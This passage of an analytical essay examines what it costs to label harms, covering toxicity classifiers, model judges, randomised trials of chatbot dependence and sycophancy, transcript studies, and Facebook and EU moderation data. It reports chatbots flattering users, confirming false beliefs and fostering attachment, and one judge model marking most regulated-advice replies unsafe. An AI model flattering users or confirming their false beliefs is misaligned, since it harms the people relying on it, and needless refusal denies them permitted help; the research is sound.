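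Perspective's score measures something narrower than harm. Its definition of a toxic comment is one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Rauh and colleagues explain that Perspective was trained on online comments, including those on Wikipedia and the *New York Times* website, and that it scores a comment without the surrounding conversation. "They should all be killed" sounds like a threat on its own, but not after a sentence about experiments with a bug in them. The definition also concerns the people who read a comment, while many tests of language models are meant to measure harm to the people a text describes.

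Hartmann and colleagues collect examples of the resulting errors. Early versions of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. It has also flagged replies that argue against hate, and it misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark changed too.

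A developer who uses Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the finished model may never notice such errors. If the filter wrongly removes text about gay men, the model learns to write less about them and then gets a better grade for doing so. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after 31 December 2026. Its replacement will need labels, and a new classifier trained on Perspective's scores would repeat its errors.

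Labels in newer datasets can also be unstable. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports that annotators reversed the harmful-or-safe label on 27.5% of the prompts they relabelled from WildGuardMix, a dataset used to train safety classifiers. They relabelled only prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong, so the share in the whole dataset is probably much lower. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another (kappa 0.55), so some of the reversed labels may be no better than the originals.

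### What a label costs in money

Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations. In each one, the worker wrote the attack, picked the more harmful of two replies at every turn and rated the overall success. At four turns per conversation, that is about $0.38 to $0.48 per comparison, close to the $0.50 in the budget example. Workers hired through the freelance platform Upwork, which also supplied the reviewers, earned $20 an hour.

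PromptLayer lists Llama Guard 4 at $0.18 per million tokens. The table uses these two published prices. The specialist's fee, the reading times and the transcript length are assumptions.

| Labeller | Price | Work per judgement | Cost of one judgement | Cost of 1,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance reviewer | $20 an hour | 3 minutes | $1 | $1,000 |
| Specialist | $150 an hour | 10 minutes | $25 | $25,000 |
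| Llama Guard 4 | $0.18 per million tokens | 2,000 tokens | $0.00036 | $0.36 |

Preparation adds to the cost of specialist labels. Before labelling anything, Kim and colleagues held five one-hour workshops with more than 100 people with disabilities, then five working sessions to settle the categories. This preparation is one reason their dataset has only 175 prompts.

### Whether model judges make hard labels cheap

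Having a model label a text costs almost nothing, but label cost here means the cost of a label that a developer can trust. In Meta's own tests on English replies, Llama Guard 4 flagged 69% of the unsafe replies and 11% of the safe ones. Across seven other languages, it flagged only 43% of the unsafe replies.

Larger models do better, and sometimes match people. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority vote of five models agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.2% of judgements about 500 sampled replies. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), models and people gave the same severity score to written reasoning about 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. That comparison used only 80 samples. Both results are averages over many kinds of harm, and the models in *Omni-SafetyBench* were weakest at deciding whether a reply was harmful, because the harm was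 sometimes implicit.

Three studies give results by category. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares three models with human annotators on 1,680 examples of possible manipulation. *IndicSafe* (2026) compares GPT-4o with human annotators on a 5% sample of a safety test for South Asian languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with each other on replies to 356 English requests. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

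| Study | Comparison | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kran and colleagues | Models with people | Generating harmful content: 0.90 to 0.98 | Changing the meaning of a user's text: 0.42 to 0.56; sycophancy: 0.27 to 0.73 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o with people | Harmful instructions: 0.71 | Ambiguous prompts: 0.56; conspiracy theories: 0.59 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Models with each other | Violence and other overt harm: 0.60 | Regulated advice and automated decisions: −0.04 |

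The figures are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different samples and measures, but in every row the models were more reliable on overt harm. Models also have trouble with specialist subjects. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model judge's agreement with two mental health experts on 100 counselling dialogues was low, with kappas of 0.33 to 0.39. The judge caught most of what the experts marked as harmful, so many of its mistakes were probably false alarms.

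The figure for regulated advice is negative even though the six judges gave matching verdicts on the safety of those replies about 74% of the time. The verdicts matched that often mainly because most of the judges labelled nearly every reply safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of them unsafe, on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. The other judges were apparently applying a different policy. A developer can fix that part of the problem by writing down its policy, as Glaese and colleagues did with their specific rules.

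Omissions are harder to fix. When a chatbot predicted someone's credit score without any caveat, one judge did not flag the missing warning, although its instructions included checking for one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they measured consistency and can't say which judge was right. Most of the judges in these tests are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may detect more omissions.

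*DarkBench* includes a "user retention" category, which covers chatbots that try to befriend the user. Models' labels for this category agreed fairly well with people's, with kappas of 0.62 to 0.72, which is encouraging for harms like emotional dependence. The test prompts made labelling easier by asking openly for friendship. In one, the user wanted to talk to the chatbot every day, and a model answered that it would be delighted. A model judge can label such replies cheaply, but not whether the user came to depend on the chatbot.

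Automated judges that disagree on individual replies can still be useful for comparing systems. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), pairs of automated judges had kappas between 0.47 and 0.66, and each judge was more sensitive to some harms than others, but their results showed broadly the same trends when averaged over many replies. As with human labels, a developer can accept more noise in a release test than in training data.

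So far, model judges have made overt harms much cheaper to label and some subtler ones moderately cheaper. Where a label depends on specialist knowledge or contested norms, a developer still needs people to do the labelling, or at least to check the judge. Model judges therefore widen the price gap between easy and hard labels, but the developer can spend the savings on hard ones. In the budget example, if a reliable judge made abuse labels almost free, the developer could spend nearly all of the $50,000 on 2,000 dependence labels, and total damage would fall from 90.5 units to about 82.

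## User studies: the cost of labelling harm that appears over time

To find out whether users come to depend on a chatbot, researchers have to follow them for weeks and compare them with people who had a different chatbot or none. The strongest studies are randomised trials, which assign chatbots by chance so that people who were already lonely are spread across the groups.

### Choosing what to compare

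*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day study by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 2,539 US adults to talk to OpenAI's ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and assigned each person to one of nine conditions. The conditions combined three forms of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4, contact with other people from 0 to 5, and emotional dependence and compulsive use from 1 to 5.

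Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did contact with other people. Every participant had a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Heavier users ended the month lonelier and more dependent than lighter users, after adjusting for their starting levels. A one standard deviation increase in daily use was associated with 0.10 points more dependence and 0.03 points more loneliness. But participants chose how long to talk, and they may have talked longer because they were getting lonelier.

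The randomly assigned conditions give better evidence about causes. After adjusting for daily use, people assigned the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than people assigned text. But the expressive voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4), so the adjustment leaves out any effect the voice had by lengthening conversations.

981 people, or 39%, completed the study. Fang and colleagues excluded participants who skipped three days in a row, sent very few messages or returned surveys late. The results therefore leave out people who disliked the chatbot enough to stop or were too unwell to keep up.

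In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute randomised the behaviour suspected of causing harm. They made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 reached the final session. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

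Compared with the cold versions, the warm versions raised sadness at the end of the week's conversations by 6.0 points and the intention to seek AI companionship in future by 5.8 points, both on scales from 0 to 100. Meanwhile, the warm versions' lead in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. A single conversation had no detectable effect on later intentions, so a one-session test would have missed the increase.

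The warm versions did not measurably affect health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. This is strong evidence against a large average effect within a month, but not against harm to a few vulnerable people or harm that takes longer to appear. The result also doesn't settle whether attachment is a harm when well-being stays the same.

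*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial in which sycophancy slightly reduced people's satisfaction with real-world social interactions. The researchers assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot were asked to have 12 conversations about personal decisions, and 84% completed all 12. People with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations.

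The researchers detected no change in time spent with others, intellectual humility, or how well participants felt other people understood them. They had preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure, so that result is weaker evidence than a main outcome would be. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep, because sycophancy should matter most there. Its effect in ordinary use could be smaller.

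### Null results and benefits

Some trials find no harm. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the 155 who remained showed no significant difference in loneliness, social health or the effect they perceived on their relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to report that it had helped their relationships. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

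This trial was too small to rule out effects like the one on social satisfaction. With about 78 people in each group, it had roughly a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Its results do make large average effects from three weeks of light use less likely.

Chatbots may also do some good. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt better straight after talking to the warm versions than to the cold ones, although this advantage shrank over the month. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) mentions an early laboratory finding that structured dialogues with a chatbot can improve well-being in the short term. Its own six-week randomised trial tests an app built to improve well-being, including whether it protects students from a decline. A developer who trained a chatbot to end every emotional conversation quickly might remove such benefits along with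 the harm.

Users also act on what chatbots tell them. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Following advice can help or hurt users, so labelling the harm requires finding out how things turned out for them as well as what they did.

### Lost skills

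Skills are easier to measure than loneliness, because researchers can take the AI away and set a test. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but after losing it they did worse than people who had never had it, and they gave up more often.

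A poor score immediately after AI help may reflect a lapse in effort rather than a lost skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that such results don't establish lasting loss, and cites another study in which people benefited from AI help and showed no later decline. How people use the help may also matter. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Their later skill depended more on how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than on how often they asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

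The best-known evidence from working life concerns colonoscopies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of 19 experienced doctors whose hospitals had introduced AI assistance. After the introduction, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Two related measures of detection did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

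To answer the question about the student in the earlier example, researchers would have to run a trial in which they assign some students a chatbot, test everyone's algebra without it in June, and perhaps test them again the following year.

### Person-weeks and seconds

A person-week is one participant taking part for one week. The table gives the total person-weeks for each of the four chatbot trials. The totals include only people who finished, except in the sycophancy trial, where the total includes everyone assigned.

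| Trial | People counted | Lost before the end | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 61% | 4 | 3,924 |
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,820 | 10% | 4 | 7,280 |
| Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) | 1,364 | 16% with a chatbot, 10% without | 3 | 4,092 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 155 | 15% | 3 | 465 |

Most of a person-week is ordinary life, so it measures exposure rather than work. The time participants spent talking to ChatGPT is a fairer comparison with labelling. In the first trial, 981 people talked to it for an average of 5.32 minutes a day over 28 days, or about 2,435 hours in total. If a reader needs ten seconds to label an abusive message, readers could label about 877,000 messages in that time. The trial also required a four-week wait, which is about 242,000 times as long as the ten seconds needed for one label.

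The money is a smaller obstacle. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who completed the study, or $98,100 in total. That is nearly twice the developer's whole budget in the budget example, and it would buy about 196,000 abuse labels at the $0.50 each assumed there. But it is a small sum for a company like OpenAI, and the result can inform decisions about a product with hundreds of millions of users. If the largest developers run too few of these trials, the wait and the difficulty of using the results in training are therefore more likely reasons than the price.

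The cost rises steeply as harm becomes more diffuse. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

people. A difference of 0.20 takes about 390 people per group, while a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,300. Halving the effect quadruples the number of participants. Rare harm is difficult for a similar reason. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 981 people would have a 37% chance of including no such user.

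Longer studies also lose more participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The study links sustained companionship with less contact with people, and that in turn with lower well-being. But participants chose for themselves whether to use Character.AI, so the link could arise because people with shrinking social lives kept using it.

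### What transcripts can reveal

Reading transcripts is much faster, provided that the harm leaves a trace in them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might weaken a user's hold on reality, values or choices, which they call "disempowerment potential". It takes three forms:

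- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot confirms a false belief, for example that the user's family is part of a conspiracy.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a love interest messages that the chatbot wrote word for word.

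A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" on the three forms. It also rated four circumstances that might make them worse: attachment, dependence, vulnerability and treating the AI as an authority. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that the user had acted on a false belief or regretted an action. Finally, models grouped and summarised the conversations so that the researchers never read users' messages.

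Severe cases were rare. The most common form, severe reality distortion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two forms were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Rates varied widely by topic, with moderate or severe potential of some form in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those on software development. The models detected signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs of a regretted action in 0.018%.

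Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such exchanges, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where users had acted and showed signs of regret, but it stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted a false belief, perhaps because they hadn't noticed. These ratings cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to rate, so they don't show that users liked the distorting replies themselves or would have disliked better ones.

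The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. Choosing by its scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering answers. On these prompts, the reward model did not noticeably favour such answers, as users appeared to, but it did not correct the problem either.

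The rates are uncertain, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading them as precise. A person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second measure is lenient, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Fifty conversations are also too few to detect a low rate of false alarms. If the models wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe reality distortion, those errors would account for 750 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases.

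A better classifier would reduce those errors, but it would still have only what users type to work from. It can measure how often a pattern occurs and on which topics. Users sometimes come back and describe the result, but most who regret sending a message probably don't. For privacy reasons, this study examined each conversation separately, so it could not follow one person from week to week. Transcripts also can't show how similar users would have fared with different replies, which a trial can measure.

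A classifier may also rely on the wrong signs of dependence, such as intimate language. Fang and colleagues found that, among heavy users, those assigned non-personal topics were more dependent than those who chose their own. A classifier that looked for declarations of affection would miss someone who asks a chatbot for advice on every small decision.

### From a group result to a training label

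Suppose a developer accepts that sycophantic replies lower satisfaction with other people by 0.20 standard deviations over three weeks. The developer can't tell from this figure which replies to discourage, because it is an average over a group of people and a period of time.

Labelling every reply to an affected user as harmful would create many false labels. Kirk and colleagues looked for participants who grew sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. They estimate that giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one produces one additional case. About a quarter of the people with warm versions showed the pattern, so a group of 23 would contain about six cases. About five of those would have occurred with a cold version too, and the data don't show which one the warm version caused. Even for that person, the harm could have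 come from any one of about 20 conversations, or from all of them together.

A trial could in principle measure the effect of a single reply by changing that reply and leaving the rest alone. Suppose a user of the sycophantic chatbot received 84 replies, seven in each of 12 conversations, and each reply contributed equally to the lower satisfaction. One reply would then account for 0.0024 standard deviations of the difference. Detecting its effect would take about 2.8 million people in each group, by the formula above. If the harm arises only from repetition, even this trial would detect no effect, because no single reply has an effect of its own.

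The practical alternative is to label a style that a trial has tied to an outcome, such as the warmth that increased attachment. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models for relationship-seeking, from 1 to 10. A developer could train against high scores. Some researchers avoid trials altogether by training on a model's simulation of what happens after the reply.

Labelling by style also has problems. Attachment peaked with moderately warm versions and was lower with the warmest, so making an extremely warm chatbot slightly cooler could increase attachment. The median model released in 2025 was somewhat cooler than the peak, so if the result for Llama carries over to other models, making it cooler still should reduce attachment. But the trial found no effect of warmth on emotional or social health, so a developer who trained on these labels would have evidence that users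 would become less attached, but not that they would be better off.

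## Social media moderation: nudity, hate speech and election harm

Social media companies had to choose between cheap and expensive labels years before chatbot developers did. Most people can recognise a naked body at a glance, but recognising hate speech takes knowledge of the language and the situation, and exposing a foreign campaign to influence an election can take a team of investigators. Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, has published figures on some of these harms since 2018, so outsiders can see how its treatment of each changed as its technology improved.

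### The first enforcement figures

Facebook released its first enforcement figures in May 2018. For each kind of banned content, it gave a proactive rate, which is the share of the content it acted on that it had found before any user reported it. The figures in the table cover the first three months of 2018. Most come from Rosen's *Facebook Publishes Enforcement Numbers for the First Time*. The one for terrorist propaganda comes from Schultz and Rosen's *Understanding the Facebook Community Standards Enforcement Report*, which also explains how the company counts.

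| Content | Pieces acted on | Proactive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 837 million | nearly 100% |
| Terrorist propaganda (ISIS, al-Qaeda and affiliates) | 1.9 million | 99.5% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 21 million | 96% |
| Graphic violence | 3.5 million | 86% |
| Hate speech | 2.5 million | 38% |

The rate falls from nudity to graphic violence to hate speech, as labels get more expensive. A few weeks earlier, according to VentureBeat, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told analysts that it was "much easier to make an AI system that can detect a nipple" than one that can identify hate speech. Mike Schroepfer, then the chief technology officer, explained the difference in a 2020 interview with IEEE Spectrum. A system can recognise a naked person without understanding any language or culture, but the meaning of a remark can depend on the week's news. "I wish you were in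 the mosque" probably meant nothing a week before the 2019 shooting in Christchurch, New Zealand, but could be a terrible thing to say a week after it.

Rosen also said that Facebook's software couldn't reliably use context to distinguish someone spreading hate from someone describing an attack on themselves to raise awareness. He added that the software needed large amounts of training data, which the company often lacked for less widely used languages and for cases that users seldom reported. The shortage of reported cases can perpetuate itself, because a classifier trained on few reports misses most cases, and the company must then rely on users to report them, which they seldom do.

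The rules also affect the cost of labels. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, the company removes sexual imagery by default, in case the people shown are under age or didn't consent to its publication. Reviewers therefore don't have to find out whether those people consented, but the company accepts that it will remove some harmless pictures. A similar rule for hate speech, such as banning every post that contains a slur, would also remove posts by people quoting abuse they had received.

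Terrorist propaganda fits the pattern less well. Someone has to judge whether a video of an ISIS fighter is propaganda or news, yet Facebook found almost all the propaganda it removed before users reported it. Schultz and Rosen mention that trained staff looked for such material and that Facebook prioritized removing it quickly. The severity of the harm therefore seems to have mattered as well as the cost of labels.

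These figures measure the results of detection and are weak evidence of how much was spent on it. Facebook's reviewers had to check the hate speech that its technology flagged, so each removal may well have cost more than removing a nude photograph. Facebook could have spent heavily on hate speech and still had a rate of 38%, because the problem is difficult.

### One label for every copy

A platform can avoid paying for a new judgement when someone uploads the same image again. After a reviewer bans a picture, a program computes a hash, a short code derived from the file. The platform adds the hash to a list and blocks any new upload whose hash is on it. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Platforms can also use perceptual hashes, which are similar for similar pictures and so still match after someone has resized or slightly cropped the picture. If the platform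 accepts matches that are too loose, it will also block innocent pictures.

With hash matching, the labeling cost per post falls as the post recurs. If a review costs $1 and the platform then blocks 10,000 copies, the cost is a hundredth of a cent per copy. Web links allow the same saving. Schultz and Rosen give the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing one malicious link. Once Facebook detects the link, it can remove all 10 million posts.

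Once a fact-checker has labeled a piece of election misinformation, which may take a day, labeling its copies takes almost no further work. Schroepfer described a tool for reviewers who find, say, a picture telling people to vote on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday. The tool searches the platform for every photo with the same text and every video that mentions the claim. Facebook could also scan old posts again after a fact-check.

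Hash matching doesn't help with harm that takes a new form each time. In the last quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company's platforms sent a US clearing house more than 2 million reports about shared images and videos of child sexual abuse, and over 660,000 about inappropriate interactions with children. A list of known images can catch a reshared picture, but not an adult's first message to a child. Chatbots pose the same problem because they write most replies afresh. A chatbot could give a thousand users the same discouraging advice about their sisters without any two replies matching, so its developer needs a classifier that can recognise the advice in new words.

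### What a proactive rate leaves out

A high proactive rate doesn't mean that a platform catches most of the harm. It is

proactive rate = content found before any user report / all content acted on

This fraction excludes content that the platform never acts on. Suppose users publish 10,000 hateful posts. The platform removes 500, of which it found 485 itself and users reported 15. Its proactive rate is 97%, although it has removed only 5% of the hateful posts. If it then makes reporting harder and users report only five posts, the rate rises to 99% while removals fall to 490.

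Something similar seems to have happened at Facebook. By October 2021 the company was reporting a proactive rate of more than 97% for hate speech. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform* summarises estimates from leaked internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published that month. In March 2021 a team of employees had estimated that automated systems were removing posts that accounted for 3% to 5% of hate speech views, and 0.6% of all content that broke its violence and incitement rules. The documents also showed that two years earlier Facebook had cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. These changes made its public statistics look better.

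Facebook replied that the leaked documents were being used to "create a narrative" that its technology was inadequate. Fox Business' *Facebook says hate speech on platform has dropped nearly 50%* reports that the company pointed instead to prevalence, the share of all content views that are of rule-breaking content, which it said had fallen by almost half in three quarters. A month later, *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) put the prevalence of hate speech at 0.03%, down from 0.10–0.11% when Facebook first published the figure.

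Both sets of figures could be right. When Facebook's software suspected a post but wasn't confident enough to delete it, the platform showed the post to fewer people, which lowered prevalence without removing anything. The leaked estimates may also miss some of the software's successes, because a post deleted before anyone sees it generates no views. Prevalence is the better measure of how much hate speech people see, while the leaked estimates are better evidence of how far the software was from recognising hate speech confidently enough to delete it. A senior engineer wrote in 2019 that without a major change in strategy it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% of views in the short to medium term.

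Expensive labels make a harm expensive to measure as well as to remove. To estimate prevalence, Facebook samples views and has reviewers label each one. In early 2018 it estimated that 7 to 9 of every 10,000 views were of banned nudity. With a simple random sample, that precision would take about 307,000 labels, or about 850 hours of work at ten seconds per label and more than 10,000 hours at two minutes. Facebook needed fewer labels because it sampled more heavily where it expected to find violations.

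The measure also assumes that harm within a category is proportional to the number of views. This is a reasonable approximation for unwanted nudity, but less so for a harassment campaign, in which the hundredth insult may hurt more than the first. Nor does the measure capture harm that arises only from several posts together.

### Whether investment made hate speech cheap to label

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 38% in early 2018 to 80.2% at the end of 2019 and 88.8% in the next quarter. Over the same two years, the number of pieces of content it acted on rose from 2.5 million a quarter to 9.6 million. The change in reporting inflated the rate, but it can't explain why Facebook acted on almost four times as much content. More hateful posts or broader rules could account for some of that increase, and better technology probably accounts for a large part.

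The technology reduced the number of labels Facebook needed. Earlier systems learned only from examples that people had labelled, so, as Schroepfer explained, Facebook could develop them only as fast as it could assemble the data. Newer systems first learned by predicting missing words in raw text, which requires no human labels. Facebook also replaced its separate hate speech models for each language with one that handled 40 languages. The shared model matched the English model and did much better than the separate models in languages with little data, because labels in one language now helped with others. Other models analysed text and images together, which helps when, for example, a photo of Rice Krispies treats looks innocent but the caption calls them a "potent batch".

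This took a great deal of money and people. In 2020 more than 1,000 engineers were working on such tools, alongside 15,000 content reviewers. Facebook put these resources into harms that are expensive to label, including hate speech, which is evidence that companies don't simply work on whatever is cheapest to label. It was under pressure to do so. In 2018 Zuckerberg had promised Congress better AI and more staff, and in June 2020 a group of major advertisers announced they would stop buying ads while they reviewed their position.

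The cost of labels seems to have influenced when protection arrived, so a company could care equally about two harms and still protect people from one much sooner. Facebook began using AI to find banned images in 2015, and by 2016 its systems were reporting more offensive photos than its users were. Its systems overtook users in reporting hate speech between early 2018 and the end of 2019, two or three years later.

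The investment made it cheaper to flag likely hate speech, but the leaked estimates suggest that labels reliable enough for Facebook to delete a post remained expensive. The benefits also varied by language. According to EFF, a digital rights group, leaked documents showed that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. EFF describes worse failures in languages with fewer resources. The same label may therefore cost more in Arabic than in English.

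Bullying was even harder to detect than hate speech. In the third quarter of 2021, Facebook's proactive rate for bullying and harassment was 59.4%, far below its rate for hate speech. Davis and Bhattacharyya explain that the same sexual insult can be a joke between close friends and bullying when several strangers post it. Software often can't distinguish the two without a report from the target. Instagram's rate was higher, at 83.2%, so the cost of a label may also depend on how people use a platform.

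Facebook published the prevalence of nudity in 2018 but did not publish that of bullying until November 2021, when it reported 0.14–0.15%. Even then, it counted only posts that a reviewer could recognise as bullying without further information, a restriction also described in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Bullying and Harassment*. The figure therefore omits the cases that are most expensive to label. If someone taunted a teenager with a joke that only her classmates understood, the figure would not change, so a manager trying to reduce it would have no reason to work on such cases.

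### Elections and the EU's moderation database

Facebook chooses which harms its figures cover and how to define them. Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required large platforms to record each moderation decision in a public database. Each record includes a category, such as violence, and whether software made the decision, but not the post itself.

*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023) analysed 156 million moderation decisions from eight platforms over the first two months.

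| Category | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Outside the scope of the platform's service | 49.1% |
| Illegal or harmful speech | 28.5% |
| Pornography or sexualised content | 8.8% |
| Violence | 6.7% |
| All ten other categories, including misinformation | 7.0% |

By this count, platforms acted on harmful speech more than three times as often as on sexual content, although harmful speech generally costs more to label. The rarity of misinformation in the count fits the claim about cheap labels better, because someone has to check the facts before labelling a post false.

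But neither comparison has a baseline, because the database doesn't record how many harmful posts the platforms left up. If users wrote ten times as many hateful comments as sexual posts, these shares would mean that platforms acted on hateful comments only about a third as often. Misinformation may be rare in the database because platforms have few rules against it, or because they often attach a correction instead of removing the post.

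Nearly half of all decisions are labelled as falling under the scope of the service, which can cover age limits, forbidden goods and nudity. The true share for sexual content could therefore be much higher than 8.8%. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) describes a similar flaw in the current version, where the catch-all category for breaches of a platform's terms has subcategories for nudity and adult sexual material. Almost everything a platform removes breaches its terms, so a moderator often has two correct categories to choose from and no rule for choosing.

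The totals also mostly reflect TikTok, which made 64% of the decisions. On Pinterest, 81% of decisions concerned sexual content. TikTok reported about 100 million decisions and X only 270,000, although TikTok had only 1.5 times as many EU users. A hateful comment should cost roughly the same to label on either platform, so most of this difference must come from something else, such as what people post, what the rules forbid or how each company fills in the form.

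The data on automation bear more directly on label cost. Software made 61% of all the decisions without human involvement. Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated the odds that a decision in each category was fully automated, adjusting for platform, content type and other factors. Compared with decisions about the scope of the service, the odds were 0.013 times as high for harmful speech and 0.012 times as high for sexual content. By 2023, platforms were therefore automating decisions on speech about as readily as decisions on sexual content of the same format. This supports the view that investment had made it cheaper to act on hate speech, although the data don't show how many of the decisions were correct.

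Non-consensual behaviour had by far the lowest odds, at 0.0001. The category is rare. Software can identify what a picture shows, but usually not whether the person in it agreed to its publication. Platforms still seem to rely on people when the label depends on a fact outside the post.

Elections are a test of how platforms respond when a risk rises for a few months. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion decisions by the same eight platforms from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections in June. The platforms' risk assessments had described extra measures such as dedicated teams and closer monitoring. If these measures involved removing more posts or removing them faster, the change should appear in the database.

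The number of moderation decisions grew only slightly faster around the elections on most platforms, and delays between publication and moderation stayed broadly stable. Tessa and colleagues also found no general sign that platforms had dealt with election posts after the vote. They could link only one of the eight most prominent spikes in activity to the elections, a surge on 11 September in which LinkedIn acted against comments containing election misinformation from several weeks earlier. They could make the link because LinkedIn had chosen a specific category for harm to elections.

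The platforms may have acted in ways these results don't capture. A platform can restrict political advertising before a campaign begins, which wouldn't appear in a count of removed posts. It can also act against the people behind the posts. Schroepfer gave the example of a foreign government running Facebook pages that pose as American groups. Every post on these pages may follow the rules, so a reviewer reading them individually would find nothing to label. Investigators have to connect the pages through signs such as a shared administrator. Meta disrupted three covert influence operations, from Iran, China and Romania, in the first quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Even if each investigation had taken months, three would be hard to notice among hundreds of millions of database entries.

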